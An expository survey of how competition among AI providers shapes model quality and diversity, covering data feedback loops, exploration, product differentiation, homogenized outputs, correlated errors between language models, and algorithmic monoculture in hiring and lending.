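In *Competing AI*, Ginart, Zhang and colleagues (2020) model competing predictors that each start with a small random sample of data. Users arrive one by one, and each picks a predictor. A user is e^α times as likely to pick a correct predictor as an incorrect one, so α measures how well users can tell which predictors are right. Only the chosen predictor receives the true answer and adds it to its training data.

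With α at zero, four predictors of hand postures all did about equally well on each posture. With a large α, each neural network did well on one or two of the five postures and badly on the others. Among eight predictors trained on census records, one came to specialise in men and another in women. Competing predictors were also less accurate on the whole population than predictors trained on the same number of randomly assigned cases. For linear regression with k competitors and perfectly informed users, Ginart and colleagues prove that the average error can reach at least 2k/(k + 1) times that of a single predictor, which is a third higher with two competitors and almost double with many.

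Low accuracy on the whole population need not hurt users who can find the right specialist, but splitting the data can make each predictor less accurate. In one of the paper's illustrations, a single predictor with all the data is right 90% of the time, and two that divide it are each right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right for 72.25% of users and exactly one is right for 25.5%. To match the single predictor, users must choose correctly in about 70% of the cases where only one is right.

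*Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose* (Su and Dean, 2024) models providers that learn from one user at a time. Each user picks a provider at random with probability ζ and otherwise picks the most accurate one. The chosen provider then adjusts its model slightly to reduce its error for that user, and these adjustments shrink over time. Su and Dean prove that the models settle where small changes no longer reduce the average error users experience, though a different set of models may have a lower average error.

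Experiments with film ratings from 69,474 people and employment records for 47,777 people in Alabama compared three separate providers with three that shared all their data. When users mostly chose well, the separate providers gave them lower error, because sharing kept the models from specialising. When users mostly chose at random, sharing gave lower error, because each model learned from about three times as many people.

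### Reaching other providers' users

A provider can escape the loop by paying for data. Kwon, Ginart and Zou (2022), in *Competition over data*, give 18 predictors a budget and run the competition for 10,000 users. When a predictor's prediction for a user is uncertain, it offers to buy that user's data, for instance with a discount. The user accepts even if another predictor would be more accurate, and picks at random if several make offers.

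Buying data made the predictors more accurate on average. On the hand-posture data, their mean accuracy rose from 0.405 without purchases to 0.464 with a budget of 400 each. But the accuracy of the predictor that users chose usually fell. On insurance records, it went from 0.875 to 0.814, measured after the buying had stopped. The predictors had become more alike. On census records, a measure of how much their predictions varied fell from 0.371 to 0.187.

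A calculation shows how both results can hold. Suppose a user is 7.4 times as likely to choose a given correct predictor as a given incorrect one. If half the predictors are right for each user, users get a correct answer 88% of the time. If instead all the predictors are right for 60% of users and wrong for the rest, the predictors' average accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, but users get a correct answer only 60% of the time.

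Providers becoming more alike is less of a problem when users stay with a provider out of habit. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) studies users who follow a fixed habit with probability τ and otherwise choose the most accurate provider. When τ is at least half, a provider can end up with an arbitrarily large error on the whole population, even though a model that works well for everyone exists, because it fits its habitual users and never learns about anyone else. The paper's remedy is for the provider to query its rivals and train on their answers. This helps if the rivals are good enough, for instance if one is a known market leader. In experiments with film ratings, census records and product reviews, this training closed the accuracy gap for the affected models.

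### Why competitors may experiment too little

So far, providers have learned passively from whichever users chose them. A provider may also need to explore, which means trying options that might be worse to find out whether they are better. When an option does turn out worse, the provider's current users get worse service, and they can leave.

In *Competing Bandits* (2020), Aridor, Mansour and colleagues study two firms that each commit to a learning method before the first user arrives. A "greedy" firm always uses the option that looks best so far. In the theoretical version, users know both methods and always choose the firm with the higher expected quality. Being greedy is then at least as good for a firm as any other method, whatever the rival does. A firm that explores looks slightly worse at that moment, so the next user goes to its rival. The firm learns nothing from that user, so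 it looks no better to the one after.

In the simulations, users have less information and choose the firm with the better average result over its last 100 users. Each firm has ten options, and 2,000 users arrive after an initial period in which each firm has some users to itself. The table shows the market share of a firm that explores by Thompson sampling when it competes against a greedy rival. Thompson sampling tries each option as often as that option seems likely to be the best.

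| Success rates of the ten options | 20 initial users each | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many close to 0% or 100% | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| Spread evenly from 25% to 75% | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| One at 70%, nine at 50% | 68% | 62% | 65% |

Exploring loses when some options are very bad and the firm has had little time to rule them out. In the top-left case, one firm won all 2,000 users in at least half of the runs. Exploring wins from the start when no option is much worse than the others. *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation* (2019) proves a similar result for a different game, where players explore less when each tries to outscore the other.

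Less attentive users make exploration safer. When Aridor and colleagues had 10% of users choose at random, the exploring firm's share in the hardest case rose from 43% after 2,000 users to 76% after 10,000. Without the random users, it stayed at about 30%. This is the opposite of the usual lesson about accuracy, that users do better the more carefully they choose. A head start also encourages exploration, because a firm with no rival yet cannot lose users to one. The model leaves out prices, and a firm that could pay users to tolerate its experiments might explore more.

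### Users who care about the long run

Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022), in *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, consider users who choose one of two platforms and stay for the whole learning period. Suppose the platforms do not share data, and the best learning method is worth 60 to a user who is alone on a platform and 90 if everyone is there to provide data. A platform that has all the users can keep them with a method worth only 70, because anyone who left alone would get at most 60. Any value to users from 60 to 90 is possible in equilibrium. Users never get less than 60, since a rival could then attract them, but competition does not guarantee them more.

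Sharing data removes the advantage of having more users, but each user would then prefer a platform that explores little and learns from experiments on the other platform's users. Jagadeesan and colleagues study a problem with one safe option and one uncertain one, and show that platforms using the same method cannot reach the best outcome, which is 90 in this example. If users value future results as much as present ones, the outcome lies strictly between 60 and 90. Whether a regulator should require sharing therefore depends on how bad the equilibrium would be without it.

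### How strong is the loop for language models?

Dean and colleagues suggest that if one language model is better at creative writing and another at homework, each will attract more of the prompts it already handles well. There is little direct evidence of how much providers gain by training on conversations, because they publish little about it. *Echo* (2026) argues that professional use exposes an AI agent to specialised requests that are missing from the internet, and that learning to handle them attracts more users. This is a plausible case for deploying agents widely, but the paper does not measure the size of the effect across competing providers.

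*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts the same idea into an equation. A provider's stock of useful data grows by η for each token it serves and loses a fraction μ per unit of time as users' requests change. If usage Q is constant, the stock settles at ηQ/μ, so doubling usage eventually doubles the data. In the model, one firm takes the whole market if feedback is stronger than a certain threshold, and several can coexist if it is weaker. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether real providers are above this threshold, because η depends on how well a company turns its logs into training material.

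The loop is likely to be weaker for language models than in the experiments. Ginart and colleagues started some predictors with only three examples, whereas a language model starts with a large part of the internet. In their proofs, the guaranteed damage shrinks as the starting sample grows, unless users choose perfectly. A large model can also serve many groups at once, and a chatbot can ask a programmer which version of a library they have. Finally, the simulated provider always receives the right answer, but a real provider often learns from a conversation only whether the user seemed satisfied. Coding is closer to the theory, since the provider may see whether the code ran.

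Recent market data fit a weak feedback loop between user data and model quality better than a strong one. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that developers improved most in the categories where they lagged behind competitors, while keeping some of their particular strengths. If data from existing users were the main source of progress, developers would probably pull further ahead where they were already strong. Developers can also improve by buying data, learning from rivals' outputs or working on their weaknesses.

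Language models can also learn from each other's users indirectly, because people publish what the models write and later models train on it. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) tested whether the most popular provider would pull the others towards its own style. One small model, Phi-2, wrote 28%, 50% or 90% of the text on which a group of models trained. The other models ended up no closer to Phi-2's text at any of these shares than when every model wrote an equal amount.

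## Does competition make models more alike or more different?

In 1929 the economist Harold Hotelling described two sellers choosing where to set up shop on a street. The same setup works for two chatbots whose answers lie somewhere on a line from 0, as brief as possible, to 1, as thorough as possible. Users' tastes are spread evenly along the line, prices are equal, and each user picks the chatbot closer to their taste.

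If A is at 0.25 and B is at 0.75, each gets half the users, and the average user is 0.125 away from their preferred answers. But if A moves to 0.65, everyone below 0.70 is closer to A, and its share rises to 70%. B has the same reason to move inwards. In the only equilibrium, both chatbots are at 0.5. The companies still split the market equally, but the average user is twice as far from their preferred answers.

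Price competition, by contrast, pushes the chatbots apart. Two companies that sell the same thing undercut each other until neither makes a profit, because each can win the whole market by charging slightly less. Suppose a mismatch costs a user $20 times the square of the distance, and the companies set prices after choosing their positions. At 0.25 and 0.75, each earns $10 per customer above cost. If A moves away to 0, its share falls from 50% to 46%, but its margin rises to $13.75 because B now has less reason to undercut it. A's profit, averaged over everyone in the market, rises from $5 to $6.30. B has the same incentive, and in equilibrium the chatbots stand at 0 and 1. The average distance is then 0.25, the same as when both stood in the middle without price competition, but the chatbots are now too different for their users instead of too alike.

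More competitors can help even when prices are fixed. Two firms choose the same position, but *On the Geographic Incentives of Multiple Concurrent Proposers* (2026) notes that with four or more firms, some equilibria are spread out. Four chatbots can settle in pairs at 0.25 and 0.75, which brings the average distance between a user and the nearest chatbot back to 0.125.

Being different seems to give AI companies some protection from competition. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) finds that the most capable model at each price does not take nearly all the demand, whereas it would if users agreed on which model was best. A provider can therefore keep customers, and charge them a markup, while a rival has the more capable model.

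### When identical outputs are worth less

Users who compete with one another may also want different models. An advertiser gains little from a slogan that matches a rival's. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) studies producers who all use generative AI to make content for the same market.

Each possible output has a value d, which a producer earns if nobody else makes the same thing. If C producers make it, each earns

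d / C^γ,

where γ measures how heavily the market penalises duplicates. With γ = 0 there is no penalty. With γ = 1 the producers share the value equally, and as γ grows without limit, only unique outputs earn anything.

A producer picks a prompt and settings, and the model draws an output at random. Raghavan assumes that she can make the probabilities more even or less even but cannot change their order, so if the model is more likely to produce one slogan than another, she cannot reverse that by rewording the prompt. Without a limit like this, two people could get entirely different outputs from the same model, and there would be no similarity to explain.

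Take two producers, two slogans worth 3 and 2, and γ = 1. A lone producer would always make the slogan worth 3. If both do so they earn 1.5 each, and either would do better with the other slogan, which is worth 2 unshared. In the symmetric equilibrium, each makes the better slogan with a probability p at which the two slogans pay equally well:

3 × (1 − p/2) = 2 × (1 − (1 − p)/2).

The solution is p = 0.8, and each slogan then pays 1.8 on average.

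Social welfare in this example is the total value of the slogans produced, counting duplicates once. If both producers must make the better slogan with the same probability p, welfare is highest at p = 0.6. The equilibrium p is higher, so there is too little variety. This happens because a producer who duplicates the better slogan still earns 1.5, all of it from her rival's earnings. Welfare is 3 if both always make the better slogan, 3.6 in equilibrium and 3.8 at the optimum.

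The next table shows the same calculation for stronger competition. It gives the probability of making the better slogan, so a figure closer to 50% means more variety.

| Producers | Penalty for duplicates | Equilibrium | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Share equally (γ = 1) | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | Share equally (γ = 1) | 68% | 55% |
| Very many | Share equally (γ = 1) | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | A quarter of the value each (γ = 2) | 67% | 60% |
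| 2 | Duplicates earn nothing | 60% | 60% |

Raghavan proves in general that adding producers or raising the penalty never makes the equilibrium less varied, and that the equilibrium is never more varied than the optimum. Welfare in equilibrium is also at least half of the best possible welfare.

A second model can add variety that no prompt could. If only one model is available and it favours the better slogan, the two producers can expect to earn at most 4 together, which happens when one always makes that slogan and the other makes each slogan half the time. If another provider sells a model that favours the other slogan, they can earn 5. The game shows that a distinctive model would find customers, but it doesn't show that a provider will build one, because Raghavan takes the available models as given.

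### Why the best model alone can be worse in a crowd

Suppose people need an answer to a question that has many valid answers, and those who give the same valid answer split one point. Model A gives the same valid answer 90% of the time and an invalid answer 10% of the time. Model B gives each of seven other valid answers 10% of the time and an invalid answer 30% of the time. A benchmark that tests each model alone would score A at 90% and B at 70%. The table shows how people divide between the models when nobody can gain by switching.

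| People | Use A | Use B | Points per user of A | Points per user of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If all five people in the third row followed the benchmark and used A, they would get only 0.20 each. A's accuracy comes from a single answer, which is worth less as more people give it.

Raghavan found the same reversal in Scattergories, a word game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter, such as a fish beginning with S. Six small open-weight language models played 25 combinations of letter and category. Players chose only the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Players who gave the same answer shared the point. Raghavan collected 2,000 answers from each model at each temperature for each combination, had a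 seventh model judge which were valid, and used them to simulate games of up to 15 players.

For a lone player, Llama 3.1 was the best of the six models, giving a valid answer 92% of the time, compared with 68% for Phi-3.5. With more players, Phi-3.5 did better. When players could choose between the two, a lone player chose Llama and a clear majority of any large group chose Phi. At high temperatures, much of the variety in Llama's answers came from wrong answers, while Phi could produce many different correct ones. As the theory predicts, temperatures rose with the number of players, and wherever there was an equilibrium, its temperature was no higher than the socially optimal one.

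In every pairing of the six models, both models had users once there were enough players. Even Llama 3.2, which was worse than Llama 3.1 at every level of competition, kept a minority of users. The models are small and date from 2024. The scoring treated "swordfish" and "sword fish" as different answers, which probably overstates the variety a little.

A second experiment did not require exact matches. Between 2 and 20 players each chose one of four image generators, which drew an app icon from a written description. The player whose image came closest to the real icon won. Players did not all choose the strongest generator, CogView4, and the images became more varied as players joined. The images were still less varied than under the best assignment of generators to players, but users got images nearly as close to the target as that assignment would have given them.

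### Why models come out alike anyway

**Training data.** Most language models first learn to predict text using broadly similar collections of writing. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared the internal activity of unrelated models on a scale where a score below 0.5 is supposed to mean no relationship. Every pair scored above 0.5. The average was 0.46 before training, when the models' weights were random, so their shared architecture cannot explain all of the similarity. Similar data and training objectives are a plausible cause. But similar internal activity need not produce similar behaviour. Usama (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems and concluded that they process their inputs alike but do not share reasoning strategies.

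Fortier, Chen and West (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, which examines where a model's stock phrases come from. They took a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and trained it to answer requests with about a thousand examples. Thirty of these were metaphors, none about the topics they planned to test. The model still favoured certain metaphors when asked for one about time, nostalgia, doubt or language. It must have picked these up from the text it first learned to predict.

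The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic to the examples. When it was the image the model already favoured, it appeared in 48% to 92% of later answers. A single implausible metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, did not catch on, and 48% of the metaphors for time still involved rivers. Fortier and colleagues conclude that this stage of training can amplify sameness but not introduce it. Their results qualify this slightly, because the sandwich metaphor did catch on after five to seven copies were added.

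**Common base models.** If later training mostly amplifies tendencies already in the base model, companies that start from the same open-weight model will produce models that favour the same answers, even if they train on different examples. Differences in later training can still matter in other ways. In Raghavan's experiment, the two Llama models, both made by Meta, ranked possible answers more similarly than most other pairs, yet both had users.

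**Public benchmarks.** A leaderboard can make models more alike because it gives every developer the same target. In the model of Raman and colleagues, developers divide their spending among skills to win more head-to-head comparisons. Developers who are equally good as each other at building each skill can all settle on the same mix. Even developers who turn spending into skills in quite different ways can end up alike. In one example with two such developers, the leaderboard gives one skill 65% of the weight, and both build models that are strong in that skill and weak in the other.

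Developers specialise in different skills when their advantages are large enough. In another example, the leaderboard weights two skills equally, and each developer is four times as productive in a different one. Each then spends only on its strong skill, because a small amount spent on the weak one would return half its cost.

On LM Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers, scores have converged more clearly than strengths in particular categories. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. For each additional ten points a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next release typically gained an extra 4.8 points there. Yet after adjusting for each developer's overall strength, 29 of 104 developer-category pairs stayed above average or stayed below average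 in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was always relatively good at creative writing. These differences in relative strength grew at first and later shrank. Raman and colleagues do not claim that the leaderboard caused any of this, and developers might have worked on their weaknesses without it.

**Training on rivals' outputs.** Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models, but they can also use the method to copy a competitor's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the companies accused, and GPT, Gemini and Grok to the models said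 to have been copied.

Distillation makes a student model more like its particular teacher. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored how similar agents' habits were on customer-service tasks, including whether they made the same optional checks. After they trained a Qwen model on 200 transcripts from Claude Sonnet 4.5, its similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which had no part in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. Distillation also brings the wording of a student's answers closer to the teacher's. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), training on a teacher's answers raised this similarity from 0.788 to 0.862 for a Qwen model and from 0.814 to 0.874 for a Llama model.

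Yang and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 82.7% for similarity to Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 83.0% for Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 and 76.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Kimi's score is consistent with Anthropic's accusation, but it cannot prove how Kimi came to resemble Claude.

Leading providers have a strong reason to prevent copying, because it lets rivals offer similar capabilities at much lower cost. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods reduce the amount of data harvested by around 90% to 99%. If these reductions last, copying, one of the cheapest ways to make models alike, will become harder.

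### Variety between models and within one model

Two models can differ from each other while each gives all its users the same answer. If 100 people are divided between two such models, they will get only two different answers. If the two models are identical but each picks at random from 100 equally likely answers, the same people will get about 63 different answers. When there are many users, variety within each model therefore matters more than the number of models, because there will never be nearly as many providers as users.

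It is hard to get varied answers from a single model by changing the prompt. Raghavan gave each of the six language models 11 different prompts at three temperatures. Some prompts asked for answers nobody else would think of. A standard clustering method still sorted all the results by model without error, so changing the prompt altered the ranking of answers less than changing the model did. Fortier and colleagues collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended questions from several models. After the first stage of instruction training, responses to the same question were already very similar, and later stages made them only slightly more so.

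Buying access to several models does not guarantee varied answers, since *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) finds that different leading models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions. Deployers that all choose from one pool of models, as in *Market Games for Generative Models*, can differ only as much as the models in that pool do.

### Where each force is likely to win

The value of variety depends on the task. Two models that both solve an equation correctly should agree. In Raghavan's game, a model that ranked every output by its true value could keep the whole market against any rival, so other models have a place only because no model is that good. Even when many outputs would be acceptable, variety is valuable only if duplicates make the people who produce them worse off. Teachers who use AI to write homework problems have no reason to avoid duplicating each other's work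 unless one of them publishes the solutions.

Those people must also be able to tell that sameness is hurting them. An advertiser may notice that a rival's campaign looks familiar. A job applicant, though, seldom learns that her letter resembled 50 others, so she has no reason to change provider and the provider loses no business.

Cost can also make models more alike. If a model's habits come mostly from the text it first learned to predict, a distinctive model may need distinctive data and an expensive training run, while a late entrant can use distillation to get something like the leader's model more easily. Falling prices encourage companies to differentiate, as in Hotelling's model, because a company in a price war has more to gain from offering something its rival does not.

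Raghavan expects homogenization to fade in competitive markets. That is plausible for advertising, design and other work where duplicates visibly lose money, but harder to believe for everyday chatbot questions, where a user loses nothing when a stranger gets the same answer. Usage is spreading across developers. Raman and colleagues calculate that the effective number of developers on OpenRouter, a count that rises as traffic is shared more evenly, grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. But users can spread across many companies because of price, speed or habit and still get much the same answers.

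## How alike are competing models today, and who is harmed?

A user who doubts one model's answer can ask another company's model. This check is useful only if the two models tend to make different mistakes. Researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes, mostly on multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to tell whether two wrong answers are the same.

### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. It uses records from two public leaderboards. On Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, and on a Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 mostly open models answered 12,032. When both models in a pair were wrong on Helm, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among each question's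 three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

In Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis of Helm, more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. Two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both were one standard deviation more accurate, the figure was about 74%. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points.

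Those models belong to the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3, but newer tests support the same conclusion. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), whose full pool of 67 models includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports error correlations for 15 leading models. A correlation of 0 means that two models' errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always fail together. The average was 0.46 on a mix of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on a hard one. All 15 models were wrong on about 3% of the questions in each set. A standard statistical model based only on the correlations between pairs would have predicted 0.1% and 0.5%, so those correlations understate how often every model is wrong. But the 3% is based on only 22 questions, and a few errors in the answer keys would change it noticeably.

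Shared mistakes also matter when companies use one model to grade another's answers. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the mistake as correct, and Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate less accurate models for this reason. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested how well six frontier judges from the GPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini families choose the better of two answers. On the RewardBench test, the average error correlation was 0.42 between judges from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini judges, so a rival's frontier model is hardly a more independent check than another model from the same provider. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07. The average across all six frontier judges was 0.44, which makes them equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges by the usual formula,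 6/(1 + 5 × 0.44).

The highest correlations come from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The average correlation barely changed when Spiro removed the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. On average, all three models overestimated the chance of "yes".

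Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had picked up the models' biases after ChatGPT's release. On 179 questions that were open at the time, the human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than would be expected from the forecasts becoming more accurate. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

### Similar ideas and similar values

Open-ended requests have no single correct answer, so researchers measure how similar the answers are to each other. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 requests, such as writing a motto or describing a product. An embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. On a scale where identical texts score 1, answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated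 requests. Repeated answers from one model were more alike, averaging above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

Answers to unrelated requests are a weak baseline, because any two answers about time will resemble each other more than either resembles an answer about oxygen. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had similarity scores of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Answers to the same request in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some excess similarity, but much less than the original comparison implied.

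The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated it with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% of the answers used a river. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Nobody knows how varied human answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

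*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared the values expressed in 21 models' answers with the preferences of 15,000 people surveyed in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests with several possible answers, some leaning towards religion and tradition and others towards secular reasoning, or some stressing security and others self-expression. Their preferences varied widely within every country, while the models' answers were more alike. In English, nearly all of the models' answers leaned secular and towards self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of participants' preferences.

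A grieving person who wants a reply that draws on their faith is therefore unlikely to gain much by switching providers, but asking differently might help. When the researchers sampled four answers separately from one model, at least one was traditional 15% of the time on average. When they asked the model for four answers reflecting diverse values, this rose to 60%. So the models can produce the missing answers but rarely do so by default. Rewording the request helped less in Schaeffer and colleagues' work on metaphors, where it made the most common idea less dominant but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas.

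### How much agreement should we expect?

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that no measurement can show that models agree more than expected without an assumption about how often unrelated models would agree. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Two models each have a 90% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 50% chance on a hard one, and their errors on any given question are independent. If we knew only that each model is right 70% of the time overall, we would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of questions.

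The two models agree on 82% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, which averages 66%, eight points more than expected. The extra agreement arises only because the same questions are hard for both models, so it isn't evidence of shared flaws. If the test had contained only the easy questions, expected and actual agreement would both have been 82%.

Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide real similarity. Suppose two identical models answer the same 70 of 100 questions correctly. A researcher with data only on these two could conclude that 70 questions were easy and 30 were nearly impossible, which would explain all the agreement. That explanation would fail if other models did equally well on both sets of questions. Jo and colleagues saw this pattern on Helm, where OpenAI's models seemed almost unrelated when analysed alone, but more alike as the analysis included more models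 from other companies.

When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline for all the Helm models, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. They cannot tell whether the models are independent or are all so similar that the method mistakes their shared weaknesses for hard questions. The evidence from Hugging Face is clearer. The models there fell into two clusters that matched their developers better than their accuracy, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists.

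The forecasting correlations also have a baseline problem. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome. If half the events happen, two forecasters who independently pick random numbers between 40% and 60% will have errors correlated at about 0.99. Spiro compares the models' 0.77 average with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but takes that range from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much more alike the models are than people.

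A user seeking a second opinion is misled if both models are wrong, whether the cause is a hard question or a shared flaw. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy, because encouraging companies to build more varied models will not help much with questions that are hard for any model.

### When employers share a ranking

Hiring is the standard example of how shared errors can hurt the firms that rely on a model. Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three candidates. One candidate is a star and the other two are equally ordinary, but nobody knows who the star is. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an AI ranking, which is the same for both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest available candidate on its list. This setup comes from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), with simple numbers added here.

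| Where the ranking puts the star | Each firm's own ranking | Shared AI ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 70% |
| Second | 20% | 15% |
| Last | 20% | 15% |

If both firms use their own rankings, the first to hire misses the star 40% of the time. When that happens, the second firm has a 30% chance of ranking the remaining ordinary candidate above the star, so both firms miss the star 12% of the time. If both use the AI ranking, they miss the star whenever it is ranked last, which happens 15% of the time. The AI ranking is more accurate, but when it ranks the star last, the second firm can't correct the error because it uses the same ranking.

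The next table gives each firm's chance of hiring the star, with A's first.

| | B uses its own ranking | B uses the AI ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses its own ranking** | 44%, 44% | 40.5%, 50.5% |
| **A uses the AI ranking** | 50.5%, 40.5% | 42.5%, 42.5% |

Each firm is more likely to hire the star candidate if it uses the AI ranking, whatever the other firm does. In equilibrium both use it, and each has a 42.5% chance of hiring the star, compared with 44% if both used their own rankings. The star would be most likely to find a job, at 91%, if one firm used the AI ranking and the other used its own, but the firm using its own ranking would gain by switching.

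Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a trap can arise however accurate the firms' own rankings are, under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must still be better on average than its second choice. Second, a firm that hires after another must do better when the earlier firm used a less accurate ranking. Some common models of ranking errors meet both conditions, but in at least one other, sharing a ranking makes no difference. The trap also requires the AI ranking to be only somewhat better than the firms' own. In the example, if the AI ranking put the star last less than 12% of the time, the firms would be better off sharing it.

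The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 in equilibrium instead of 0.552, and in another example the loss is about 4%. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) reports that when firms can choose freely among ranking methods, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of the maximum possible, and usually much closer to the maximum. A firm whose rivals all use the same ranking can gain by finding good candidates whom that ranking overlooks. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that sharing advice does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it studies. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that even firms with a shared ranking can limit the damage if they consider their rivals' likely choices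 instead of simply following the recommendation.

### Applicants and repeated rejection

Shared rankings can help some applicants even when they hurt employers. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) study a large market where applicants also have preferences among firms. If all firms share a ranking, an applicant who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm, so they can take the job they like best. With independent rankings, an applicant may get an offer only from a firm low on their list.

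Independent rankings serve employers better. An applicant then needs only one firm to rate them highly, and the best applicants are the most likely to find one. As the number of firms grows, the firms collectively hire only the best applicants, provided that very large rating errors are rare. If such errors are common, being hired becomes a matter of luck instead. Independent rankings also favour people who can apply to many firms, since each application is another chance at a high rating.

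Kim and colleagues tested these predictions in simulations with 60 real résumés, 30 firms with one job each, and 20 language models. When every firm used the same model, applicants got jobs higher on their lists, but someone who sent 30 applications was only about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Among employers that used language models, results were worst when all firms shared one randomly chosen model and best when each used a recent model from one of five companies. The recent models' errors were more correlated than those of a random selection, but for employers the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

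The most common worry about monoculture is that the same people will be rejected everywhere. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all firms used the same model, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same quarter. Some of the people rejected everywhere may have been unsuitable for the job.

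Hedden and Raghavan reply that getting an interview matters much less than getting a job, and that the number of jobs does not depend on how firms rank people. With three candidates and two jobs, one person is left out whether or not the firms share a ranking. If nothing is known about the rankings, each candidate has a one in three chance of being left out either way. A shared ranking may change who is left out, but whether it makes any group worse off depends on how biased the available rankings are.

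This reply is convincing when the number of jobs is fixed, but much less so for loans, because a bank can lend to everyone whose score is high enough. Suppose each of five banks wrongly rejects 10% of reliable borrowers. If their errors are independent, all five reject one reliable borrower in 100,000. If they share a model, all five reject one in ten. Hedden and Raghavan accept that polyculture lets more people through when the threshold is fixed. The people most exposed to shared errors are therefore those applying for things that are not in limited supply, such as loans or insurance policies.

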